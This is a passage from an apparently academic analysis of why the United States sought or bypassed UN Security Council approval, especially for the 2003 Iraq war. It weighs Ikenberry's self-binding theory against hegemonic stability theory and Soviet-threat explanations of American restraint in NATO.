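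Bush took the matter back to the UN in September 2002. France and Russia rejected the first American draft, which would have authorized force in advance. After eight weeks of negotiation, the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441 on 8 November. It found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply, and warned of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported obstruction, the Council would meet to consider the situation. The text did not specify whether force would then require another Council decision.

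The inspectors returned that month and found no stocks of banned weapons. On 24 February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. They needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, but only Bulgaria openly joined them. On 6 March Bush promised to call a vote whatever the likely result. On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said that France would vote no. The sponsors withdrew the draft without a vote on 17 March, and the invasion began on 20 March.

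### The legal argument

The American and British governments argued that they already had the Council's authorization. On their reading, Resolution 687 had only suspended the authority to use force granted in 1990, and a material breach of the ceasefire revived it. In Resolution 1441, the Council had found such a breach and given Iraq a final chance to comply, which the two governments said Iraq had not taken. They also argued that the Council had agreed to discuss any further breach but had not required a new decision before states could use force.

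Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, was less sure in private. On 7 March he advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that a second resolution would be the safest course, although a reasonable case could be made without one. He also rejected the broad right Bush had been claiming for the United States to strike first against possible future threats. Ten days later he told Parliament that the authority to use force existed, without mentioning these reservations.

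Critics replied that Resolution 678 was about freeing Kuwait, and that only the Council could end a ceasefire whose terms it had set. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, had also assured the Council that Resolution 1441 contained no "hidden triggers" for war. In his defence, he had added that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. The Council probably reached unanimity only because its members could read the text differently. But an ambiguous text is a poor basis for claiming permission to invade a country, and most international lawyers agree that the war was illegal, according to Thompson (2011), in *Why Did Bush Bypass the UN in 2003?*

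Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned over the war. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the BBC in September 2004 that it was illegal under the Charter, and a Dutch committee of inquiry found in 2010 that it had no adequate legal mandate. The British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, did not decide whether the war was legal because it said only a properly constituted and internationally recognized court could do so. No international court has ruled on the invasion. The inquiry did find that the government had reached its legal conclusion in a way that was "far from satisfactory", that peaceful options remained when the war began, and that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by acting without majority support.

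### Why a strong state asks

The United States could have invaded Iraq without spending six months at the UN. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, observes that since the Gulf War states have behaved as if failing to get the Council's approval would harm them. He thinks governments value its approval because they want reassurance about what a war will lead to, not because they regard the Council as a court or a moral authority. In his account, a Council decision gives them a shared signal of whether the United States has overstepped a limit that they should defend together.

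Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) focuses instead on information. Because the Council's members have diverse interests, foreign governments can infer from its approval that the state using force has limited aims. Their publics, who know much less about the dispute, can infer that the consequences will probably be acceptable. Approval from a group of closely allied states would be less informative on both points.

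These theories explain why Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, wanted to go to the UN. "It's nice to say we can do it unilaterally," he told Bush in August 2002, "except you can't." Vice President Dick Cheney warned that going to the UN would lead to endless debate and delay. Bush took the issue to the UN that September, but in March 2003 he invaded Iraq without Security Council authorization.

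The United States gave up fairly little by spending months at the UN, because it was using the time to move its forces to the Gulf. It gave up more in negotiating Resolution 1441, when it dropped the explicit authorization in its first draft, the one phrase that would have settled the legal argument in its favour. American officials also seem to have taken the Council's opinion seriously, since they withdrew their draft of a second resolution, breaking Bush's promise of a vote, rather than lose the vote.

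Thompson finds the decision to invade without authorization puzzling. He expects leaders to act alone when they need speed or surprise, need little help, expect little opposition, or have core interests at stake and no hope of approval. In his view, Iraq met none of these conditions. He blames the shock of the September 11 attacks, advisers who disliked international institutions, and a badly run White House in which Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, controlled much of what Bush heard.

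This account of the decision is plausible, but it weakens the case for lock-in. If long experience inside institutions changes what leaders want, as Jervis suggested, it should have changed Cheney, who had been defense secretary during the Gulf War of 1991, and Rumsfeld, who had been ambassador to NATO.

### What the breach cost

The 1991 Gulf War suggests that the Council's approval might have brought the United States more allies and money in 2003. More than thirty countries joined the 1991 coalition, and allies paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion the war cost the United States. In 2003 only Britain, Australia and Poland joined the United States in combat, and no country offered to pay most of the cost. By 2011 Congress had approved roughly $800 billion for Iraq.

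The total costs of the 1991 and 2003 wars are not comparable, because the first lasted six weeks and the second became an occupation of more than eight years. The allies also had better reasons to pay in 1991, when Iraq had seized one oil producer and was threatening another. Thompson says acting alone dramatically raised the cost of the 2003 war but does not estimate by how much. Most of the money was spent fighting an insurgency that a UN resolution might not have prevented.

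Turkey provides more precise evidence. American planners wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and offered about $6 billion in grants. The Turkish constitution allows foreign troops into the country only where their use is legitimate under international law. On 1 March 2003, 264 members of parliament voted for the plan, 250 voted against and 19 abstained, which left it three votes short of the required majority. Polls showed that the great majority of Turks opposed the war, and many feared that it would produce a Kurdish state, but the vote was so close that a Council resolution could easily have changed the outcome. American ships carrying a division's equipment had to sail on to Kuwait, although Baghdad still fell within three weeks of the invasion.

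The United States also had trouble finding foreign troops for the occupation. In July 2003 India declined to send a division of perhaps 17,000 soldiers, saying it could consider the request if there were an explicit UN mandate. In October the Council authorized a multinational force in Resolution 1511, but India still sent no troops, so the missing mandate was apparently only one of its reasons.

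### Soft balancing

Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that other states were resisting the United States through soft balancing, which was milder than the resistance balance-of-power realists had expected. Pape defined it as the use of non-military means to delay, frustrate and undermine aggressive American policies without directly challenging American military power. States might deny the United States the use of their territory, for example, or tie it up in diplomacy. The leading examples were the campaign by France, Germany and Russia against the second resolution and Turkey's vote.

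Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied that ordinary politics explained these events at least as well. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, was behind in the polls in 2002 and campaigned against the war because voters disliked it. Turkey worried about the Kurds, and Russia had oil contracts with Iraq, which also owed it money. Governments often disagree with the United States about a policy, and Brooks and Wohlforth would call this balancing only if those governments were trying to limit American power itself.

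They are more persuasive about motives. For the self-binding account, though, it matters more whether resistance raised *L*, the loss the United States suffered for breaking the rule. A Turkish vote cast out of fear of the Kurds closed the northern route just as effectively as one cast to restrain the United States would have. The harder problem for the account is that most of the resistance was brief. Germany let American forces use their German bases throughout the invasion. In May 2003, nine weeks after the war began, the Council voted 14 to 0, with France and Russia in favour, to recognize the United States and Britain as occupying powers and let them spend Iraq's oil revenue.

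Patrick Porter, a realist at the University of Birmingham, similarly argues that the strongest states mostly break rules with impunity in *Roundtable 13-7* (2021), by Craig, Drieschova and colleagues, a debate about his book *The False Promise of Liberal Order*. He notes that people warned the invasion would rupture relations with Europe's democracies, but France quietly provided intelligence and later rejoined NATO's military command, while Germany continued to allow secret American flights carrying terrorism suspects.

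Without Security Council authorization, the United States lost its planned northern front, allied money and probably some allied troops, but nobody imposed a penalty large enough to make it reconsider the war. In August 2013 the British Parliament rejected strikes on Syria by 285 votes to 272, partly because members remembered Iraq. This partly supports Ikenberry's weaker claim that breaking away has consequences, although members might have minded the lack of authorization much less if Iraq had possessed the weapons and the occupation had gone well.

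### Was it a liberal war?

Ikenberry also defends his theory by arguing that the war came from ideas opposed to his own. Deudney and Ikenberry (2017), in *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War*, trace it to hegemonic realism, the view that order comes from one state's dominance. Cheney, Rumsfeld and Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, wanted to remove a threat to American control of the Persian Gulf and to show other hostile states what American forces could do. All three had called for Saddam Hussein's overthrow long before 2003, and fear of terrorists with unconventional weapons made it urgent. In this account, democracy was mainly a way to sell the war and later a plan for rebuilding Iraq, and most liberal internationalists opposed the invasion.

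Porter (2018), replying directly in *Iraq*, argues that liberals and liberal ideas were deeply involved from the start. He says that plans to transform the region drove the decision to invade and were not an excuse invented after no weapons were found. Dueck (2003), in *Hegemony on the Cheap*, had already placed Bush in a liberal tradition, running from Woodrow Wilson to Bill Clinton, of setting very ambitious goals without providing the means to achieve them.

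The evidence is mixed partly because the people involved wanted different things. Thompson describes Cheney as a hard-line nationalist but thinks Bush was motivated mainly by the hope of spreading freedom. Liberals were also divided. In October 2002, 110 Democrats in Congress, including a majority of Democratic senators, voted to authorize the war, and 147 voted against. Party is only a rough guide to who counts as a liberal internationalist, but this split doesn't fit an account of the war as either a liberal crusade or a purely realist project.

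If Porter is right, the beliefs that are supposed to make the United States a trustworthy leader also give it a reason to break the rules, because a government that regards dictatorships as illegitimate will be impatient with a Security Council that treats them as equals. The argument that democracies keep their promises more reliably would then need a large exception for promises not to interfere with dictatorships.

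If Deudney and Ikenberry are right, liberalism bears little of the blame for the war, but the war still counts against the self-binding account. More than fifty years of membership in the UN and NATO did not stop a few officials with other ideas from taking the United States to war. Deudney and Ikenberry also write that American policymakers have "naturally gravitated" towards hegemonic realism as the country's role has grown, which makes the invasion look less like an accident and more like expected behavior for a hegemon.

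Wohlforth objects in Craig and colleagues that Porter never compares the liberal order with any other, so he cannot show that liberalism caused its excesses. Porter grants in reply that liberal ideas are not uniquely likely to cause overreach, because very powerful states of all kinds come to think themselves exceptional. Both accounts therefore allow for the same explanation, that in 2003 the United States was strong enough for its leaders to act on whatever ideas they had.

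### Before and after Iraq

Ikenberry called Bush's strategy "a radical departure" from postwar American policy in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *John Ikenberry at TPMCafes*. If he was right, we would expect the administrations before and after Bush's to have treated the Security Council differently than his did.

| Use of force | Did the United States ask the Council to authorize it? | American justification |
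|---|---|---|
| Panama, 1989 | No | Self-defence and the safety of American citizens |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1991 | Yes, successfully | Resolution 678 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | No, because it expected Russian and Chinese vetoes | A humanitarian emergency, with NATO's approval |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | No | Self-defence after September 11 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Yes, unsuccessfully | Earlier resolutions |
| Libya, 2011 | Yes, successfully | Resolution 1973 |
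| Iran, June 2025 | No | Collective self-defence with Israel |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | No | Law enforcement |
| Iran, February 2026 | No | Self-defence against an alleged imminent threat |

The United States had used force without the Council's authorization before Iraq. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo for 78 days without it, which Thompson considers a violation of a core principle of international law. But all of NATO's members had agreed to that campaign, so the United States broke a UN rule while keeping its bargain with the other democracies. In 2003 it went to war over the objections of France, Germany and Canada, which were part of that bargain. This difference between the two wars supports Ikenberry's account.

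The three most recent cases have less in common with 2003, because the United States did not seek the Council's approval. In June 2025 it bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and afterwards sent the Council a letter claiming self-defence. In January 2026 American forces attacked targets in Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York for trial. The following month the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign against Iran. Spain refused to let American aircraft use its bases for the attacks, and Donald Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain.

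The type of operation explains part of the change. A bombing raid or a kidnapping depends on surprise and needs few foreign troops, and Thompson expects a state to act alone under those conditions. The United States still goes to the Council when it wants other countries to supply soldiers. It sponsored resolutions that authorized a force to fight gangs in Haiti in September 2025 and an international force for Gaza that November, and no member voted against either.

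## Hegemonic stability theory as a rival explanation

The United States still uses the Security Council when it needs foreign soldiers, and hegemonic stability theory also explains the postwar economic order by American self-interest. On this theory, a state far stronger than the rest will create an open and stable world economy and pay much of the cost, because it gains more than it pays. It does not have to bind itself, and it supports the rules as long as they are worth the expense. If the theory is right, we can explain American restraint without binding institutions.

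The economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner developed the theory in the 1970s, as the Bretton Woods system was collapsing. All three thought the United States was losing its dominance and warned that the open economy would suffer. Robert Keohane, who disagreed with them, gave the theory its name in 1980.

### Why a strong state would lead

Kindleberger argued in a 1973 book that the Great Depression became so deep because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, lists the tasks Kindleberger gave a stabilizer: keeping its market open to imports, lending abroad when business is bad, and supplying short-term money in a crisis. The resulting stability is a public good, because every country benefits whether or not it contributes, and one country's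 benefit does not reduce another's. Small countries therefore have little reason to contribute, so Kindleberger concluded that the world needed "one stabilizer", which might have to carry more than its share of the burden.

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that open trade benefits the leading state rather than burdening it. He assumed that states want income, growth, social stability and political power. Open trade raises a large, advanced economy's income, and speeds its growth while it keeps its technological lead. Trade is a small part of its economy and its workers can change jobs fairly easily, so foreign competition causes less social disruption. It would also lose less than its partners if trade stopped, which makes its threats to stop trading more effective. Small countries join because they gain a great deal and have little power to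 lose. Medium-sized ones may need persuading, and the leader can offer them access to its market, withhold aid or undercut their exports in other countries.

In Gilpin's version, the strongest state makes rules that serve its own interests. Rising states try to change those rules once they expect to gain more than they would lose. The strongest state may also demand that other countries help pay for the order it provides, for example by threatening to cut off trade with those that refuse.

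### The arithmetic of public goods

Kindleberger's argument uses the logic of collective action that the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. Suppose that a stable monetary system is worth 100 a year to the world and costs 30 a year to run. A state that receives half the benefit will pay the whole cost, because it still gains 20. The others gain 50 and pay nothing. Heavy spending on an order is therefore not evidence of sacrifice, because a leader that looks generous can be making a profit.

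If the leader's share falls to a quarter, it gets back only 25 of the 30 it spends. On Kindleberger's logic, it then stops paying, and the system fails unless someone else takes over. Ikenberry would add the loss the leader suffers by breaking away, *L*, which includes damaged cooperation and trouble at home. The leader would gain 5 by stopping, but if *L* is 10, it does better to keep paying. The two theories therefore predict the same conduct while the leader's benefit exceeds 30, and they differ only when it falls below that. Because the United States gained so much from open trade in 1950, its support for open trade at that time does not favor either theory over the other.

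The same reasoning makes it harder to interpret a leader's compliance with rules that hurt its interests. Under hegemonic stability theory, a leader may accept a loss under one rule if breaking it would endanger an order that is worth much more. The United States may have changed its method of calculating anti-dumping duties in 2012 for this reason. The theory is hard to reconcile only with a leader that supports an order even though it would be better off without the order as a whole, and nobody has found a clear American case.

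Now suppose that no state receives more than a fifth of the benefit. A state that receives a fifth would get 20 for its 30, so it will not pay alone. Two such states together receive 40, and if they split the cost, each gains 5. Each also has a reason to keep paying, because it knows the other would not cover the whole cost alone. Cooperation is much harder with twenty equal states. At least seven would have to contribute for each contributor to come out ahead, each of the seven would gain less than 1, and all twenty would prefer to be among those that pay nothing.

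Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the theory assumes that states cannot act together in this way. If a small group can replace the hegemon, hegemony is only a special case of cooperation. His models showed that a hegemon's decline could leave the world better off and spread the benefits more fairly. We can illustrate this by adding a second project to the example, also worth 100, that costs 60. A leader that receives half the benefit will not pay for it. If its share falls to 40 while a rival's rises to 30, the two receive 70 and can afford the project together. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported Snidal's conclusion about decline but thought his argument for it was ill-founded, and offered a different model.

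The two states in the example still have to agree on how to split the cost and check that both are paying. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that several great powers can act as a "group hegemon", but only if they have a suitable institutional arrangement. The obvious candidate is the G7, the large industrial democracies whose leaders have met regularly since the 1970s. Institutions matter here because they help the powers coordinate, which is closer to Keohane's view than to Ikenberry's.

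Snidal also doubted that most international problems involve public goods. Trade is a good counterexample, because a government can lower its tariffs for some countries and not for others. In the GATT's Tokyo Round of the 1970s, only governments that signed the new codes on non-tariff barriers were entitled to the codes' benefits. A leader that can exclude countries that refuse to contribute does not have to provide for them, so Kindleberger's argument fits emergency lending better than it fits tariffs. Gowa replied in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989) that such critics had overstated their case.

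### Krasner's six periods

Krasner tested his argument by comparing the power of the leading economy with the openness of trade since 1820. He called a period more open if tariffs were falling, trade was growing relative to national income, and rich countries were trading less within their own regional blocs.

| Period | Position of the leading economy | Trade | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
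| 1820–1879 | Britain rising, with 2.2 times France's share of world trade by 1880 | More open | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain slipping, as its lead over the United States in income per head fell from 30% to 5% | Slightly more closed | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain slipping further, with 1.2 times the American share of trade by 1913 | More open | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States ahead, with 1.26 times Britain's share of trade in 1928 | Much more closed | No |
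| 1945–1960 | United States dominant, with 2.15 times Britain's share of trade in 1958 | More open | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States slipping, with 1.18 times West Germany's share of trade in 1973 | More open | No |

The theory fits only three of the six periods, a poor result for a theory about such broad trends. Keohane wrote in *Problematic Lucidity* that Krasner had "manifestly failed" to answer his own questions adequately, although he credited the article with setting the agenda for years of research. The interwar period is the most damaging exception, because the United States had the world's strongest economy yet raised its tariffs in 1922 and 1930. Krasner was unsure whether the country was large enough by then to open the system alone, but he could see that it hardly tried.

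Stephen Krasner thought the link between hegemony and open trade was roughly right but "out of phase", with policy lagging far behind power. He attributed the lag to domestic politics. Britain abolished the Corn Laws, its tariffs on grain, in 1846, when free trade suited a rising industrial power. Free trade then enriched exporters and the banks of the City of London, and eventually weakened the farmers who might have opposed it. By 1900 some protection might have served Britain better, but the groups that had grown up under free trade resisted it. The United States had the opposite problem. After a century of protection, its protected industries had easy access to the congressional committees that set tariffs, and Congress settled their disagreements by raising tariffs for everyone.

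Krasner's explanation relies on the lock-in that Ikenberry described two decades later, and Ikenberry's case is stronger because a realist needed it to explain the record. But Krasner's examples show that lock-in can occur without binding institutions. Britain repealed the Corn Laws without a bargain with foreign governments, and its policy still outlasted the power that had produced it. Nor does lock-in particularly favour an open order. In the 1920s it kept the United States protectionist when, on Krasner's analysis, openness would have served the country better.

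### Did the order outlive American dominance?

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepted that American dominance had helped create the postwar economic institutions, but argued that they could outlast it because rules are easier to maintain than to create. Governments that already have agreed procedures and regular information about one another can keep cooperating in conditions that would have prevented them from starting. On this view, the order can survive because its members still share interests, even if the hegemon was never bound.

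Events after 1970 seemed to support him. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, found that world trade had grown faster than output in every period since the war, including the 1980s, when trade grew by 2.9% a year and output by 2.1%. International bank credit rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. There were a few signs of closure. The share of American manufactured imports facing non-tariff barriers rose from 6% in 1980 to 13% in 1983, but nobody had comparable figures for the 1950s. If the United States was no longer a hegemon, the world economy was too open to fit a theory in which openness required one.

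The United States had probably not lost its dominance. Webb and Krasner calculated that its share of the industrial democracies' output fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970, but was still 40% in 1986. The early theorists had noticed a real decline and assumed it would continue. Susan Strange, a British scholar, had called the loss of American dominance a myth in 1987, and Keohane later conceded that he should have listened to her.

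His concession weakens the best evidence for persistence. If the United States was still dominant in the 1970s and 1980s, the order's survival then does not show that rules can outlast the dominance of the state that led it. Ikenberry relies on the 1990s to separate the effect of institutions from that of the Cold War, but he faces the same difficulty there. The Soviet Union had gone and the American economy was pulling ahead of Europe's and Japan's, so a believer in hegemonic stability would also have expected the economic order to last. NATO's survival is harder for the theory to explain, but Kindleberger and Krasner were writing about economics.

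Defenders of hegemonic stability theory have made it difficult to refute. If the order holds, they can say that the United States is still a hegemon, or that the effects of its decline have not yet appeared. Webb and Krasner admitted that nobody had systematically analysed these lags. Schweller's test of decline has the same problem.

Studies of other subjects and longer periods give mixed results. Barry Eichengreen compared the classical gold standard, the interwar years and Bretton Woods in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*. According to Cohen, Eichengreen found evidence for and against the theory, and found that dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a monetary system to rise or fall. More recently, Broner and colleagues used 180 years of data to show that hegemons are associated with more trade agreements, and more effective ones. This supports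 a link between dominance and rule-making, which Keohane never disputed.

In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled another forecast, made in 1984, that American "egoism" would make the country less willing to invest in leadership. That forecast looks better now than it did for much of the intervening period. The blocking of the WTO's Appellate Body and the withdrawals of 2026 are consistent with it, although they came more than thirty years later.

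### Why a leader might prefer rules

The closing of the gold window is the clearest case in which hegemonic stability theory does better than the self-binding account, since the United States dropped its obligation to exchange dollars for gold once the burden outweighed the benefit. The theory also explains why the United States tolerated the European Common Market and Japanese import restrictions. Krasner points out that the United States accepted these departures from free trade to keep Europe and Japan within its sphere of influence.

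It is harder to explain why such a strong state would want general rules, since it could use its size to get a better deal from each country separately. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) offers an answer using a mathematical model in which the largest economy chooses, in each period, between trade based on rules and trade based on bargaining power. A leader that is merely dominant gains more from bargaining power. A hegemon is so large that smaller countries may refuse to trade with it, because it could exploit them once they have invested in export industries. It then does better by offering rules that persuade them to take part.

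In the model, only a hegemon will take on the burden of setting up a rules-based system. A later, weaker leader may keep the system it inherits if it expects to lose its lead, since otherwise its successor could use bargaining power against it. This works only if leaders are patient, the lead changes hands often enough, and rebuilding the rules is hard but not prohibitively so. If rebuilding were easy, each dominant leader would abandon the rules and leave the next hegemon to restore them. Carvalho and colleagues also let leaders prolong their dominance by choosing power over rules, as some Bush officials hoped to do. This does not necessarily make leaders more likely to abandon the rules, because a leader that entrenches a power-based system will suffer more from it when its lead ends.

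The model assumes which system each kind of leader prefers in the short run, so it is not a test. It shares much with Ikenberry's account, including the bargain between the leader and weaker states, the weaker states' fear of domination, and the leader's expectation of decline. The important difference is that the model has no lock-in. The leader can easily abandon the rules at any time, and keeps them because it is worried about the future.

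Even this leaves open why the United States chose multilateral rules, meaning common rules for many countries. A hegemon can also open trade through separate treaties. Britain and France signed one in 1860, and a series of bilateral agreements then spread lower tariffs across most of Europe. The United States made bilateral agreements with 27 countries between 1934 and 1945, reducing the tariffs they covered by an average of 44%. In 1947 it joined the GATT instead. Krasner's theory accounts for the aim of opening trade in all these cases, but not for the change from bilateral to multilateral agreements. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) addresses this problem with a model in which states choose whether their agreements are multilateral or discriminatory, and whether to create institutions at all.

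A common agreement may have been less trouble than dozens of separate ones, which might explain the GATT. It does not explain why the United States gave up its power to block rulings when the WTO took over in 1995. The United States had no serious rival then, and a leader concerned only with opening other countries' markets would have tried to keep its own veto while removing everyone else's. Ikenberry's idea that a leading state exchanges restraint for cooperation explains the WTO compromise better than the leader's preference for open trade does.

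## The Soviet threat as an explanation of American restraint

Hegemonic stability theory mostly concerns money and trade, and does little to explain why the United States was fairly considerate towards the countries it defended. Many realists attribute this restraint to the American need for allies against the Soviet Union. The defence of Western Europe depended on German territory, British bases and French ports, and a government that Washington bullied too much might have declared itself neutral or come to terms with Moscow. In the terms used earlier, the Soviet threat raised *L*, the loss the United States would suffer by mistreating an ally, whether or not any institution existed.

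The explanation covers both fears that Ikenberry attributes to weaker states. The allies had less reason to fear domination because the United States needed their cooperation, and less reason to fear abandonment because a Soviet-controlled Western Europe would have been a disaster for it. Waltz (2000) writes in *NATO expansion* that American policy stayed constant for almost half a century because the Soviet threat did. He adds that the two superpowers constrained each other, although this better explains how the United States treated the Soviet Union's friends than how it treated its own.

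Having a rival does not always make a state restrained toward its allies, however. The Soviet Union also had a powerful rival and needed its allies' territory, yet it invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Moscow used institutions extensively too, to hold the Warsaw Pact together, as Henry Nau points out in the exchange between Jervis and colleagues. A realist can reply that Western European governments wanted American troops, while several communist governments in Eastern Europe would have fallen without Soviet ones. That is probably right, but it means that American restraint depended partly on the allies' consent, as Ikenberry says.

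### What NATO limited

Trachtenberg divides Ikenberry's argument about NATO into three claims: that the alliance made the American commitment to Europe firmer, that it kept the United States from abusing its power, and that the Europeans supported American leadership in return. He accepts the first. He thinks that without the alliance, an American promise to defend West Germany would have carried less weight, even with American troops stationed there. Including countries as small as Luxembourg and Iceland also helped, because it made the members seem to be defending Western civilization together and not just their own interests.

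He rejects the second claim, mainly on evidence from Berlin. The western half of the city lay deep inside East Germany, and in November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States, Britain and France end their occupation of it. During the crisis that followed, the three governments created an organization outside NATO, called LIVE OAK, to plan what to do if the communists cut off access to the city. The United States consulted Britain and France but was prepared to act alone if they refused.

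The United States had also set up its own military headquarters in Europe, EUCOM, partly so that it could fight without allied approval. American officials believed that NATO's integrated command alone would not let them do that.

The Berlin evidence has some gaps. Trachtenberg notes that General Lauris Norstad ran LIVE OAK while also commanding NATO's forces and the American forces in Europe, so the planning was never entirely separate from NATO, and that NATO took a more active part from 1961. The access routes stayed open, so the United States never had to show that it would fight without Britain. EUCOM's purpose can also support either side. Officials would have needed a way around NATO's command only if they expected it to obstruct them. But once they had one, the command could do little to stop them, just as the Connally reservation of 1946 left the International Court of Justice with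 little power over the United States.

### Allied refusals in 1950 and 1954

In September 1950, three months after the Korean War began, the United States offered to send more combat troops to Europe if its allies agreed to arm West Germany quickly. France, which the German army had occupied six years earlier, proposed a European army instead, with German units under a common command. West Germany did not cooperate either. Trachtenberg writes that the American threat to withhold the troops failed, and Washington had to change course. The American divisions began arriving in 1951, about four years before West Germany had any soldiers.

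The French proposal became the European Defence Community, which six countries agreed to form in 1952. Eisenhower's administration badly wanted it to succeed. In December 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that if the plan failed the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy. The French National Assembly blocked the treaty in August 1954 by 319 votes to 264. The United States stayed in Europe anyway and grudgingly accepted an arrangement that brought West Germany into NATO the following year. In the 1960s the Europeans also let an American plan for a jointly crewed nuclear fleet fail.

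Trachtenberg attributes these refusals to the allies' political weight. The United States could not build an effective counterweight to Soviet power in Europe without its allies, so it had to take account even of West Germany, which was not yet fully independent. He does not think NATO as an institution had much to do with the refusals.

Realists disagree about how much the allies mattered to the United States. Waltz points out that when France left NATO's military command in 1966, no American official claimed that the United States would have to spend more on defence as a result. If the United States could manage so easily without French cooperation, its tolerance of French obstruction is harder to explain. Political importance better explains its patience with West Germany, where any war would probably have started.

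Trachtenberg's first point also weakens his second. He argues that NATO made the American commitment so firm that a country like France could defy the United States without much fear of abandonment. But if an alliance makes a hegemon's threats to leave less believable, the hegemon loses one of its main ways to pressure its allies, which is the kind of limit Ikenberry describes. This limit probably mattered more in 1954 than in 1950, when NATO was a year old and consisted of little more than a treaty and some committees.

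In 1963, West Germany had to accept that it would not have nuclear weapons. Jervis gives NATO much of the credit for this, but Trachtenberg treats it as his main example of an ally giving way because it feared what the United States might do. In his account, West Germany's non-nuclear status was also part of a tacit understanding between the Kennedy administration and Moscow. The Soviet Union would live with the status quo in Europe, especially around Berlin, as long as West Germany remained non-nuclear. American troops would have to stay, since West Germany could not fully defend itself. If he is right, this bargain with the Soviet Union did as much as the one with the allies to keep American troops in Europe for decades.

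### Plans older than the Cold War

Ikenberry's best answer is that much of the planning preceded the Cold War. He traces the idea of an open, managed order among the Western democracies back at least to the Atlantic Charter, the statement of aims that the United States and Britain issued in August 1941. The Bretton Woods conference met in July 1944, and fifty governments signed the UN Charter in June 1945. Trachtenberg dates the start of the Cold War to 1946. Fear of the Soviet Union therefore does not convincingly explain institutions that American officials designed while it was their ally.

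Trachtenberg replies that these officials were not planning a club of democracies. Franklin Roosevelt expected the Soviet Union to help police the postwar world. In July 1945 Harry Truman accepted that Moscow would control the parts of Europe its army had occupied, and remarked, "I don't think it is so bad." Trachtenberg thinks Paul Nitze, who drafted much of the government's best-known Cold War strategy paper in 1950, was perhaps the only major policymaker of the period who consciously thought in terms of building an order.

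The UN and the International Monetary Fund predated the Cold War, but the United States had a veto in one and by far the largest vote in the other. NATO, on which much of Ikenberry's argument depends, dates from 1949, and the United States joined it because of the Soviet Union. The early plans for the UN and the IMF are therefore good evidence that Americans wanted international institutions for reasons unrelated to Moscow, but much weaker evidence that they would have accepted demanding limits without a rival.

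### European influence on American decisions

Studies of formal commands and treaties can miss the influence that allies have in private. *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), by the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, examines American decisions during the Korean War, the Suez crisis of 1956, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the negotiations that led to the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests. Jervis cites it on how far the United States listened to its allies. Risse-Kappen argued that European governments had more influence than their military strength suggested. They expected to be consulted in time, and American officials largely shared that expectation. European governments also used disagreements in American domestic politics and worked with sympathetic officials in Washington. Suez was the exception, because Britain and France concealed their plans from the United States.

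This evidence supports Ikenberry's claim that an open political system gives allies a voice. But every case dates from the Cold War, when the United States also had strategic reasons to listen. Risse-Kappen attributes much of the influence to norms that democracies share, so his findings may favour Nau, who emphasises the character of the countries, over Ikenberry, who emphasises their institutions. Jervis thinks the two are hard to separate. He suspects that transatlantic relations would have been quite different without NATO, but warns that it would be foolish to credit the alliance with all of Europe's peace and ignore the driving role of the United States.

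### The predictions for a world without the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, but NATO remained. If the Soviet threat had been the reason for American restraint, the United States should then have started to behave differently.

| | If restraint came from the Soviet threat | If restraint came from institutions |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Weakens and eventually disappears | Survives and takes on new tasks |
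| American treatment of allies | Less consistent, with less consultation | Much as before |
| American use of force elsewhere | More frequent, with less regard for allies' views | Still shaped by allies' views |
| Response of other states | They begin to balance against the United States | Allies remain inside the order |

Realists made riskier forecasts than Ikenberry did. Waltz admits that he expected NATO to dwindle and ultimately disappear, as four earlier coalitions had after victory, two against Napoleon and one in each world war. Mearsheimer had made a similar forecast in 1990. Ikenberry published his explanation in the winter of 1998–99, when he already knew that NATO had survived for seven years after the Soviet collapse, so those years count for little as a test of his theory. But he also made a real prediction, that multilateral alliances were unlikely to lose influence.

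### NATO after 1991

NATO had 16 members when the Soviet Union collapsed. It admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and had 32 members by 2024. The realist forecast clearly failed, and Waltz offers several explanations.

One is inertia. NATO's headquarters employed 2,640 officials, most of whom presumably wanted to keep their jobs. He compares NATO to the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio that turned to birth defects once polio was beaten. This is very close to lock-in, although such inertia can keep an organization alive without limiting what its strongest member does.

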